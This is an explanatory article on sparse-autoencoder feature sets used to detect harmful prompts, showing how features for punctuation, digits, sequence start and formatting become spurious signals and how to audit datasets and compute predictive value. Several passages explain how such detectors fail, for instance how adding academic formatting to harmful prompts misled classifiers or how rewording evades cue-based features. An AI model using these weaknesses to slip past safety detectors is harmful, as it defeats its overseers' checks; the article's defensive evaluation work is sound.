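# Punctuation, Sequence-Start and Number Features in Safety Feature Sets: Finding and Controlling Spurious Signals

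## What a safety feature set is and how it detects harmful text

A safety feature set is a selection of features inside a language model that appear to be associated with harmful content or refusal. Each feature is a number that a small auxiliary network computes from the model's internal state. It stays at zero on most text and rises above zero when a particular property appears, for example when the text mentions explosives or a sentence has just ended. A feature-based detector is a program that reads the features in the set and flags a text when they are active.

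Developers usually pick the features by running a collection of harmful texts and a collection of harmless ones through the model and keeping the features that fire more on the harmful texts. But the two collections rarely differ only in harmfulness. One may consist of tidy instructions and the other of forum posts without capitals or full stops. Developers may then select features that track punctuation, digits or the start of the text alongside features that track weapons or abuse, and the resulting detector will score well on any test drawn from the same two collections.

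People want such detectors because they take little compute to run and can be inspected. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) built one that needs no trained classifier and lets a reader trace every flag to a feature, a layer and a token. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built another that can interrupt a harmful response while the model is still writing it, and that doesn't require anyone to label individual words as harmful.

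### From text to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Most models also use a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, placed before the text to mark the start of the input. Models tuned for conversation also use a chat template, which adds fixed tokens to mark the user and assistant turns. These added tokens are unrelated to the topic of the text, but the model processes them like any other token, and features can fire on them.

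The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written x. Qwen3-8B, one of the models for which the Qwen Team released features, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token prompt produces 360 activations. The individual numbers seldom mean anything on their own. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction, which is a pattern spread across many numbers.

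A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It first encodes the activation:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Each row of the matrix W is a pattern belonging to one feature, and Wx measures how strongly the activation matches each pattern. The term b shifts the bar that a match has to clear. The function σ then sets to zero whatever falls short of the bar or, in some designs, everything except the k largest values. The result f(x) is a list much longer than x and almost entirely zeros. A second step rebuilds the activation from the few features that remain:

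x̂ = Df(x) + c

Each column of D is the direction that a feature contributes, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all these quantities to keep the squared distance between x and x̂ small and f(x) sparse.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. SAEs are trained without a list of concepts to find. Features are labeled afterwards, often by a language model that writes a short description based on the texts on which a feature fires most.

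Templeton and colleagues found features for bioweapons, deception and security flaws in code, which makes a detector look feasible. They also cautioned against reading too much into the existence of such features, since representing the concept of lying is different from lying. Detection has a similar problem, because a feature for poisoning should fire on first-aid advice as well as on a murder plan.

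### How developers assemble the set

An SAE produces one set of feature values per token, while the label "harmful" applies to a whole text. Pooling reduces a feature's activations over all tokens to one number, usually the maximum. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, take the maximum over every position except padding and count a feature as firing on a prompt if that maximum is above zero. They then compare how often each feature fires on safety prompts with how often it fires on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. A feature's score is the difference in log-odds between the two firing rates, where the log-odds of a rate p is log(p / (1 − p)), with a small constant added for stability. This scale lets rare features score highly. Every feature with a score above zero enters the set. Features that the public catalogue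 Neuronpedia labels as concerning biological weapons and pornography score about 15.

The Qwen Team used a simpler score, the share of toxic texts on which a feature fires minus the share of clean texts on which it fires, and kept at most the top ten features per layer. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead paired each query about a sensitive concept with a version, written by a language model, that removed the concept and kept the rest of the wording as close as possible. A feature became a candidate only if it fired mostly on the originals and seldom on the rewritten versions. The published collection covers 1,758 features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. Pairing removes many differences of form before scoring starts, but only to the extent that the language model's rewrites preserve the original form.

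### One prompt through a detector

The prompt "Give me 3 ways to poison a dog." has ten tokens, including the BOS token at the start, if each word is one token. The table shows four features across these tokens. The values are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Token | Poisoning | Digits | Full stop at sentence end | Start of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Give, me | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
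| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ways, to | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| poison | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Maximum** | **7** | **5** | **4** | **40** |

One feature activates on the topic, and the other three activate on a digit, a full stop and the start of the text. After pooling, all four look alike because each has a positive value for a harmful prompt.

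Under the rule in *Qwen-Scope*, the detector flags a text if any feature in the set activates above zero on any token. If the set contains only the poisoning feature, the detector flags this prompt but not "Give me 3 ways to cook rice." If the set also contains the full-stop feature, it flags both. If the set contains only the digit and full-stop features, it still flags the rice request but misses "how do i poison a dog", typed without a full stop.

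Fang and colleagues use pooling only to choose their features, typically 32. When the detector runs, it multiplies each feature's activation by a weight, sums the products to get a score at every token, and stops the model once the score passes a threshold. The weight is the feature's mean pooled activation on unsafe samples minus its mean on safe ones, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. If the poisoning feature has a weight of 0.9, the full-stop feature has a weight of 0.5, and the threshold is 3, the token "poison" scores 6.3 and triggers a stop, while the full stop in the rice request scores 2 and does not. Weighting can therefore keep a bad feature from triggering a stop, but it offers less protection than this example suggests, because the weight comes from the same comparison used to select the feature. If nearly all the unsafe samples end in a full stop and few of the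 safe ones do, the full-stop feature's weight might also be 0.9. The full stop in the rice request would then score 3.6 and trigger a stop.

A third design uses a small trained classifier to decide whether text is harmful. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) summed each feature's activations over all tokens, converted the sums to ones and zeros, and fitted a logistic regression, which learns a weight for every feature from labelled examples. They reached F1 scores above 0.8 on tasks that included harmful prompts, jailbreaks and toxic language. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier can put weight on any feature that separates the classes, including features for full stops.

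Published scores for all three designs are high. The Qwen Team's simple rule exceeded an F1 of 0.90 on held-out English text, and NExT-Guard averaged 90.8 out of 100 on three sets of prompts. But the Qwen Team drew discovery and test examples for each language from one pool, so any quirk of form in that pool would help both in finding features and in scoring well on the test. The team's better evidence is that features found in English also worked well on Russian and French, though they worked worse on Arabic and Chinese and worst on Amharic. Shared meaning would explain this, but shared punctuation would also explain part of it, since Russian and French end a sentence with the same mark as English, while Chinese and Amharic use their own.

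### Why features of form are so plentiful

The SAE's training objective measures how accurately it reconstructs activations, averaged over tokens. It does not take harm or meaning into account, so the activation at a comma counts as much as the activation at the word "anthrax". Commas, digits and line breaks occur in almost every text, so a feature that helps reconstruct their activations is useful constantly, while a feature for nerve agents is useful only a few times in a million tokens.

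In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 features at random from an SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base and showed a language model ten strong examples of each. A feature passed if one concept explained at least six of the ten and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. Only 17.2% passed. The rest included features that follow surface rules and features that follow no clear rule, so at most 82.8% were form features. When the same team trained SAEs on activations averaged over whole passages, the share that passed rose to 34.8%, which supports the view that token-by-token rebuilding is part of the cause. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, where 76% of the features in one SAE responded to some single token. Many single tokens are topical words, though, so a feature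 that responds to one is not necessarily a form feature.

Features can also track a token's position in the text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined features in Google's Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. Some of these tracked the distance from the BOS token, and others tracked the distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence. This information is useful to the model because predicting a full stop well depends on how far into the sentence the token is. Sentence and paragraph trackers were prominent before layer 10, while trackers of the distance from the BOS token appeared throughout the model. The choice of layer therefore changes how much positional information a detector picks up, but no layer was free of it.

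The highest share of junk features comes from *LLMSymGuard*, in which Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained an SAE on 1,500 harmful prompts. They classed 339 of its 473 active features as junk, meaning these fired mainly on punctuation, common function words or boilerplate. The SAE used activations from the first block of a one-billion-parameter model, where simple features are expected, so the proportion may not hold for larger models or later layers.

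Features of form and topic also appear together in practice. In a ranking of per-token features in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), the top feature is automatically labeled "Harmful jailbroken AI generating dangerous or offensive content", and the sixth is labeled "Exclamation marks and sentence-ending punctuation tokens".

### What makes a signal spurious

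A structural feature responds to the form of text, whatever the text is about, and is not defective for doing so. The full-stop feature in the table correctly fired on a full stop. The error occurs when a developer concludes from the full stop that the text is harmful. A spurious signal is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset because of how that dataset was put together, but fails on other data. The word "spurious" therefore applies to the inference that the text is harmful, while the feature's description of the text remains accurate.

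For example, one feature that Aswal and Hudelot classed as junk fired most strongly on the word "here", always inside the phrase "Okay, here is a hypothetical scenario", which they had put at the front of every prompt in their dataset. If a developer compared those prompts with ordinary questions that lack the phrase, the feature would separate harmful from harmless almost perfectly, but it would be useless for detecting harmful prompts that open differently.

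Li and colleagues' scores show the same dependence in real data. Their punctuation feature scored −7.27 and their feature for questions and question marks scored −6.71, so both fired far less often on the safety prompts than on Alpaca. Their negative scores kept them out of the safety set. The same formula would have let in the same question-mark feature if the safety collection had been full of questions and the general collection full of commands.

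More data does not remove a systematic difference between the safe and unsafe samples, such as one source always ending its prompts with a full stop. The difference only becomes clearer as the sample grows. Fang and colleagues argue that their method tolerates almost any choice of calibration data, provided there is enough of it to average out irrelevant background, but this holds only for accidental differences.

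Not every cue based on a text's form is spurious. If attackers append strings of odd symbols to their prompts, a feature for odd symbols carries information about attacks for as long as they keep doing so. A cue is spurious if its link to harm doesn't hold outside the data that suggested it, and you can't tell whether it holds from the feature's label.

### What a mistaken feature costs

A detector that relies on a text's form, such as its punctuation, flags harmless text with the punctuation it associates with harm and misses harmful text without it. The false alarms matter more in deployment than in a balanced test, because most real traffic is harmless.

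The closest measurement of misses concerns reasoning rather than harmful text. Wang and colleagues selected features that fired on backtracking, where a writer revises a plan, and then had the passages rewritten without cue words such as "wait". The features from two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5% of the rewritten passages. This was a hard test because the rewrites deliberately removed the words those features had fired on, but someone evading a harm detector would choose words in much the same way.

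Aswal and Hudelot measured false alarms directly. They discarded the 339 junk features and built blocking rules from the remaining 134, which had topical content. One rule blocked a prompt if any of these features fired strongly. It caught 92.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of harmless ones, so removing the features that were obviously about form was not enough to make it usable. A rule that required all 134 features to fire caught nothing. The best compromise required at least eight features to fire on the same token, which caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of harmless ones.

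Inspecting features sometimes exposes spurious signals early. Using classifiers built on a handful of SAE features, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind quickly found spurious correlations in their own dataset, which they then cleaned up. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations without an SAE, did better at the detection task, especially on data unlike the training set.

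## Comparing the form of the harmful and harmless examples

The spurious correlations that Smith and colleagues found in their data came from differences in form between two public datasets. Counting the question marks in each dataset would have revealed one of these differences before any features were scored. This kind of counting is the first step in building a detector. It requires only the texts and their labels, and the developer can use the counts to see which high-scoring features to distrust later.

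### How form reveals the label

Harmful and harmless examples usually come from different collections. Teams that test whether models refuse dangerous requests write a few hundred of them, often as short commands in a uniform style. AdvBench, for example, consists of 520 direct instructions to do something harmful. Developers often take the harmless prompts from Alpaca, where punctuation, length and layout are different. The source of a text is therefore a confounder, because it is correlated with both the label and the form. A classifier that recognizes the source can assign the right label without any information about harm.

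Benchmarks often contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested detectors of malicious prompts on 13 benchmarks, and only four contain both kinds. In the other nine, the benchmark's name is enough to determine the label.

A model's features also make a text's source easy to recognize. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a logistic regression that used SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B to identify which of 18 prompt datasets a text came from. It was right for 95.4% of held-out texts, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Some of that success must come from topic, since the datasets cover different subjects, but a single detail of form can be enough to tell two datasets apart. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that the punctuation at the end of a prompt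 separates AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly, and stripped it from every prompt before training anything.

### The question-mark feature

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE features help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training prompts. Their harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a benchmark of requests for harmful behavior, and their harmless ones came from Alpaca. In an early run, one of the features that best separated the two sets appeared to respond to question marks. They checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. The sets also differed in other ways, such as prompts ending in brackets. The team normalized the formatting to remove these differences and ran the experiment on the cleaned data. They were not sure they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless they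 had read the prompts by hand.

They then made the task harder. To some harmful prompts they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so that dangerous vocabulary appeared in both classes. The training set had 4,046 examples, and a validation set of the same kind had 1,014. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution, meaning they differed from the training data in source or style. These came from AdvBench, from an internal chat dataset and from a set of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and they used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not occur in training. The new jailbreaks were important because the team added jailbreaks only to harmful prompts, so a classifier could use their wording as a cue to the label, but memorizing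 the training jailbreaks would help it little on new ones.

The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). On activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe reached 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. About 20 features together fitted it and did well on new examples from the same sources, but they did clearly worse out of distribution. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

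Part of the loss comes from the SAE itself. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower out of distribution than a probe trained on the original activations. On test data from the training sources, the difference was less than 0.002.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite result, because they thought that a handful of interpretable features would be less likely to pick up accidental cues. To explain what happened, they distinguish three kinds of pattern that a classifier can learn:

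- **Noise** occurs in the training examples by chance and fails on new examples from the same source.
- **A spurious correlation** holds throughout the source, including its held-out test examples, and fails on data from elsewhere.
- **True signal** predicts the label in both places.

A held-out test set can expose only features that fit noise in the training data, so the question-mark feature would have passed any test drawn from HarmBench and Alpaca. Smith and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why sparse features did not favor the true signal. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAE may lack some of the directions needed to express it. The SAE may also represent spurious patterns as well as meaningful ones, in which case limiting a detector to a few features would not make it more likely to use the right ones.

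The comparison also gives the linear probe one advantage. The team think the probe would presumably have learned the same spurious cues without the SAE-based cleaning.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how badly a classifier can fail without such cleaning. They trained classifiers on activations, with Alpaca as the harmless class and ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier reached 99.4% accuracy on held-out examples from these two datasets but recognized only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench. Random guessing would have caught about half, so the classifier had learned something that misled it on these prompts.

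Grammar is a likely cause of this failure. The harmful training examples were questions, while HarmBench consists of instructions, like much of Alpaca. A classifier that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would fail in this way. Smith and colleagues' data had the opposite pattern, with questions appearing only in the harmless prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues did not test the effect of question marks separately, but their later tests on cleaned and paraphrased prompts do suggest that phrasing played a part. Their accuracy figures are also not directly comparable with an AUC of 0.999, because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the classifier's threshold.

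### Differences of form within one collection

Harmful and harmless examples can differ in form even when they come from the same source. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting prompts about biological weapons. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts, then examined the features with the largest weights. One feature that counted strongly toward "harmless" responded to requests for academic formatting. It fired on 10 to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of the prompts it fired on were harmless. Adding this kind of formatting to harmful prompts misled both the feature-based classifier and one trained directly on activations.

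The team also tried removing the feature and retraining. Performance fell on the three synthetic datasets where the formatting was common and did not change on prompts written by people. A developer testing only on those three datasets would have concluded that the feature was useful and put it back. All three had the same skew, so they could not serve as independent checks on one another.

Human judgments can also make harmful and harmless examples differ in form. In Anthropic's preference data, raters chose the better of two responses. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) compared the features of chosen and rejected responses in the harmlessness portion of the data. Features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected responses, as expected, but so were features for formal language, quotations and transition words, which seem unrelated to harm. When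 the team read the responses, they found that the rejected ones were longer. Raters often had to choose between a harmful answer and an unhelpful one, and they consistently chose the unhelpful one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. The harmful answer did what the user had asked, so it was longer and contained more quotations and references.

Checking the sources would not have revealed this difference in length, because both responses in a pair come from the same dataset. Length has a real connection to harm here, since complying with a request takes more words than evading it. A detector that relied on length would still make errors in use, where most long answers are harmless.

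Not every SAE would have revealed it, either. Bhalla and colleagues used a new type of SAE trained to keep some features steady from one token to the next. When they used a more conventional SAE on the same data, they got features such as "specific bicycle components". Comparing average lengths doesn't depend on the choice of SAE.

### Tabulating form by class

The procedure starts with a table that has a row for each property of form and a column of figures for each class. The properties below cover the differences described so far and two others that a developer can easily introduce by accident.

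| Property | What to record for each class | How a difference can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Average and spread, in tokens | Raters prefer short, unhelpful answers to long, harmful ones |
| Final character | Share of texts ending in a full stop, question mark, bracket, letter or digit | One source contains questions and the other only commands |
| Digits | Share of texts with any digit, and digits per 100 characters | Prompts in one source often ask for a set number of items |
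| Line breaks | Share of texts with any line break, and typical line length | One source keeps the line breaks of the documents it came from |
| Chat template | Share of texts with a BOS token, turn markers or a system message | The developer formats one source as conversations and leaves the other as plain text |

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of the reward models that score responses during training, includes such a table for its own data. In its medical training pairs, the preferred response averages 221.4 tokens and the rejected one 235.1, a difference of about 6%. They also contain nearly the same number of hedge words such as "perhaps", averaging 5.76 and 5.85 per response.

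The study's control pairs, which contrast a politer response with another sound one, are much less closely matched in form. The politer response is 29% longer and has 37% more hedge words. It contains an exclamation mark in 41% of pairs, and the other response never does. The study suggests that this imbalance may explain why the control model still preferred harmful responses in 9.5% of cases, because the harmful responses in the evaluation also contained more hedge words.

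A developer should make the table twice, once from the raw text and once from the tokens that the model receives. Raw text can show a difference that the model never receives. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) gives an example from a set of scientific abstracts in the M4 collection, where line breaks and double spaces are almost enough to tell human writing from machine writing. A detector built on the language model RoBERTa, which receives these characters as tokens, had a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.996. A detector built on DeBERTa, whose tokenizer discards them, scored 0.687. The tokens can also show a difference that is missing from the raw text, as with chat templates, whose tokens appear only after the developer has formatted the text.

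A fixed list of properties reveals only the differences that someone thought to count. The formatting requests in Anthropic's synthetic prompts, for example, might not stand out in any row above. SAE features can reveal differences that the list misses. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass two datasets through one language model and record the share of documents in each dataset on which each feature fires. They subtract one share from the other and examine the features with the largest differences. The Qwen Team chose its detector's features by the same subtraction, but in this comparison someone still has to explain what a high-scoring feature shows about the data, and the feature does not automatically enter the safety set.

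Jiang and colleagues also look for pairs of features that often fire on the same documents although their labels have little in common. In the Pile, a large collection of training text, features for questions and answers fired together with features for software on discussions in the style of StackExchange, a major source for the Pile. Features for biography fired together with features for category lists on Wikipedia articles. In a safety dataset, features for weapons and numbered lists could likewise fire together because the documents came from a single source.

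The model that processes the text for this comparison need not be the one the detector will run on, because the aim is to learn about the data. The comparison doesn't require an SAE either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found flaws in datasets through SAE features for full stops and numbers, and got similar results from simple methods without an SAE. According to Smith and colleagues, one such method is to run a linear probe over ordinary text and read the passages it scores highest.

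### Training a classifier on surface counts

Several small differences can add up to a strong cue even if no row of the table looks alarming. The next step is therefore to train a classifier on surface counts alone, without giving it any words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy's version uses 27 numbers for each document:

- four measures of size, namely the number of characters, words and sentences and the average sentence length
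- four measures of vocabulary, namely the average and spread of word length, the share of distinct words and the share of words that occur only once
- the rates of ten punctuation marks
- the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes
- the rates of digits, capitals, numbers, non-English characters and commands from the typesetting language LaTeX

They put all 27 features on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression to equal numbers of documents from each class. They trained it on four fifths of the documents, scored the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every document. They also computed the AUC of each feature on its own, which shows how well that feature separates the classes. For a harm detector, a developer would add the final character and the template markers to this list and could drop the LaTeX commands.

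This classifier reached macro-F1 scores from 0.833 to 0.997 on ten datasets. On the three sets of arXiv abstracts, it scored at least 0.951, while the best of the three actual detectors that Voznyuk and Grabovoy compared it with reached 0.868.

To find out what caused these scores, they refitted the classifier after reducing every run of spaces or line breaks to one space and replacing curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. The score fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on the arXiv sets and by less than 0.03 on the other seven. The human abstracts from arXiv had kept the line breaks of their source files, with a typical line of 76 characters, while the machine abstracts had come from an API as unbroken blocks. In the M4 set, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2.2% of the machine abstracts. Such a difference is a collection artifact, meaning that it comes from how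 someone gathered the texts rather than from how people or machines write.

Three other datasets of abstracts had almost no difference in formatting, yet the classifier still scored between 0.833 and 0.940, mainly because word length differed between the human and machine abstracts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy consider this a real difference in style that a detector may legitimately use, though they note that such differences can reverse in other settings.

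Normalizing spaces and quotation marks doesn't remove every difference caused by how the examples were collected. For example, Alpaca's questions would still differ in form from HarmBench's commands. A large fall in the score after normalization shows that formatting was responsible, but if the fall is small, the remaining difference could come from either harm or the choice of sources. To find out which, a developer has to check whether harmful text from other sources shows the same pattern. Command form isn't a reliable sign of harm, since people also phrase harmful requests as questions.

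An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier found no usable difference in the measured properties, though the classes may still differ in others. A high AUC means that a detector could do well on these data by using form alone, but it doesn't show that a particular detector does so.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested how far the warning can be trusted. They changed the line breaks, spacing and punctuation style of machine-written documents to match the human ones, and counted how often a public detector changed a correct answer. They then subtracted the changes caused by a similar edit that kept the machine style. Across the ten datasets, the detector's reliance on formatting had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the surface classifier's score.

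The surface score did not predict how much newly trained detectors would lose on other datasets (the correlation was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten datasets). Some detectors still lost a lot. RoBERTa detectors trained on the arXiv sets scored only 0.333 on four datasets without the formatting difference, which is what a detector gets by giving every text the same label. Normalizing the text before training raised the average to 0.652.

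David and Fomin report that in an earlier study by Fomin, classifiers for malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) when tested on datasets absent from training. SAE features tied to particular datasets did not causally account for that loss. A difference in form between the harmful and harmless examples is therefore only a possible cause of failure, and a developer still has to test whether the detector depends on it.

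Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases. Most of its accuracies were above 95%, close to those of their classifiers on activations. They take this as a sign that the activation classifiers rely on surface patterns. But the counts include words such as "bomb", so they reflect topic as well as form, and we can't tell which of the two is responsible for the high accuracy.

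Word counts provide a minimum that a detector should beat. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained two text-only classifiers on AdvBench and Alpaca, one using words and the other short strings of characters, with final punctuation removed and no chat template. On a broad test of harmful and harmless prompts, their AUCs were 0.976 and 0.987, compared with 0.996 to 0.999 for classifiers trained on the activations of five models. On 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, with each pair sharing a topic and similar phrasing, the text-only classifiers fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than guessing, and the activation classifiers fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

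The pairs remove differences of topic as well as form, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of form alone. The activation classifiers did have information that the text-only ones lacked, but the broad test could show almost none of its effect. The broad test also hid a practical failure of the activation classifiers. With thresholds set on AdvBench prompts, they wrongly blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that test, but between 69% and 99% of those in the pairs.

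## Measuring a feature's positive predictive value

Once developers know how their harmful and harmless texts differ in form, they can measure how well each feature separates the two classes. The most direct measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of harmful texts among those on which the feature fires. If a feature fires on 100 texts and 95 of them are harmful, its PPV is 95%. A feature can have a PPV this high without being a good detector of harm. The test set may have contained many harmful texts, the feature may have scored highest by chance among several thousand candidates, or it may respond to the style of the source that supplied most of the harmful texts.

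### Deriving PPV from the firing rates

PPV depends on three quantities:

- the sensitivity s, which is the share of harmful texts on which the feature fires
- the specificity c, which is the share of harmless texts on which it does not fire
- the prevalence p, which is the share of all texts that are harmful

In a collection of N texts, pN are harmful, and the feature fires on spN of those. The remaining (1 − p)N are harmless, and the feature fires on (1 − c)(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the harmful firings by all firings cancels N and gives

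PPV = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The term 1 − c is the false-positive rate. Take a feature that fires on 90% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones, and apply it to 100,000 texts:

| Prevalence | Harmful texts it fires on | Harmless texts it fires on | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The feature is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1% there are 999 harmless texts for every harmful one, so 5% of the harmless texts far outnumber 90% of the harmful ones.

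People often confuse sensitivity with PPV. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* illustrates the mistake with a blood test for prostate cancer. About 86% of patients with the cancer test positive, but that doesn't mean 86% of those who test positive have it. Similarly, a feature can fire on nearly every request for a weapon and still fire mostly on harmless text.

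Taking PPV directly from a balanced test set is a related mistake, because the result describes a service where half of all prompts are harmful. The safety classifier in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, a sensible balance for training, with a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless ones. Medical researchers have the same problem when they recruit one healthy person for every patient. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises them to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the balanced study and then put a realistic prevalence into the PPV formula.

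By the same formula, a feature with 90% sensitivity must fire on no more than 0.09% of harmless texts to reach a PPV of 50% at a prevalence of 0.1%. A set of 900 harmless texts is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the feature fired on none of them, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate would extend to 0.43%, and at that rate its PPV would be 17%.

Specificity can also change between the test and deployment. Under maximum pooling, long texts give a feature more chances to fire by accident. If a feature fires independently on each harmless token with a probability of one in a thousand, it will fire on 5% of harmless texts that are 50 tokens long and 39% of those that are 500 tokens long. If its sensitivity stayed at 90%, its PPV at 1% prevalence would fall from 15% to 2.3%.

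### Comparing PPV with the prevalence

A PPV means little until we know the prevalence in the same data. Lift makes the comparison by dividing one by the other:

lift = PPV / p

A lift of 1 means a text on which the feature fires is no more likely to be harmful than a text picked at random from the collection. A feature that fires on every text always has a lift of 1. In the worked example, the lift is 1.9 at 50% prevalence, 15 at 1% and 18 at 0.1%.

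Lift therefore corrects for the baseline, but it still varies with prevalence, because PPV can't exceed 100% and so lift can't exceed 1/p. In a balanced set the maximum is 2, and a lift of 1.9 is almost perfect. The likelihood ratio, s / (1 − c), is better for comparing features across datasets with different prevalence, and it is 18 in all three rows. Multiplying the odds of harm by this ratio gives the odds of harm once the feature has fired. At 1% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a PPV of 15%.

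Digits are a real case where a high PPV gives little information. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched datasets for surface patterns that predict the label. A language model proposed the patterns as short pieces of code that return true or false for a text. One dataset was the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the right response to a prompt. In that dataset, the pattern "contains digits" had a precision (another name for PPV) of 0.82 for the label "rejected", with an odds ratio of 2.38. An odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so a value of 1 means no association.

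How impressive 0.82 is depends on the share of all responses that were rejected. Ravuru and Srivastava don't state that share, but it follows from how the benchmark was built. For each of 450 safety prompts, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) combines one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do. The non-compliant response is the correct choice, so 75% of the responses are rejected. The lift for digits is therefore 0.82 / 0.75, or 1.09.

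We can check that 75% against the published figures. *Medical Diagnostic Tests* gives a formula for calculating the share of positives among texts without a pattern from the pattern's odds ratio and PPV. A PPV of 0.82 corresponds to odds of 4.56. Dividing by the odds ratio of 2.38 gives odds of 1.91, so about 66% of the responses without digits were rejected, and the overall share of rejected responses must lie between 66% and 82%. The same calculation for two other patterns in the list, more than five digits and apologetic language, narrows the range to about 72–76%.

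With 75% of responses rejected, these figures imply that digits occur in about 62% of rejected responses and 41% of chosen ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the PPV would be about 60% in a balanced set. The difference may arise because responses that comply with harmful requests often contain numbered steps or quantities, while refusals are usually short.

A pattern with much lower precision can be a stronger cue. In the part of the benchmark that tests factual accuracy, section headings had a precision of only 0.47 for "chosen". But only a quarter of all responses in that part were chosen, so the lift was 1.9 and the likelihood ratio was 2.7. Ranking patterns by precision alone would put digits above section headings.

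### Selecting the best of many features

An SAE has thousands of features, and developers mostly look at those with the best scores, some of which are high by luck. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with harm and fires on five texts in a balanced set. Each text is as likely to be harmful as harmless, so the chance that all five are harmful is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Among 16,384 such features, about 500 would have a PPV of 100%. If 75% of the texts were positive, as in RewardBench 2, the number would be about 3,900.

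A confidence interval for each feature doesn't solve this problem. When five out of five texts are harmful, the 95% interval for the PPV runs from 57% to 100%, so the intervals for all 500 lucky features would exclude their true PPV of 50%. The interval allows for chance in one feature chosen in advance, but the developer chose these features because their results were extreme.

Requiring a feature to fire on more texts helps, because each extra text halves the chance of a perfect PPV by luck. If all 16,384 features fired on 14 texts each, we would expect one to score perfectly by luck. At 19 texts each, the chance of finding even one would be about 3%.

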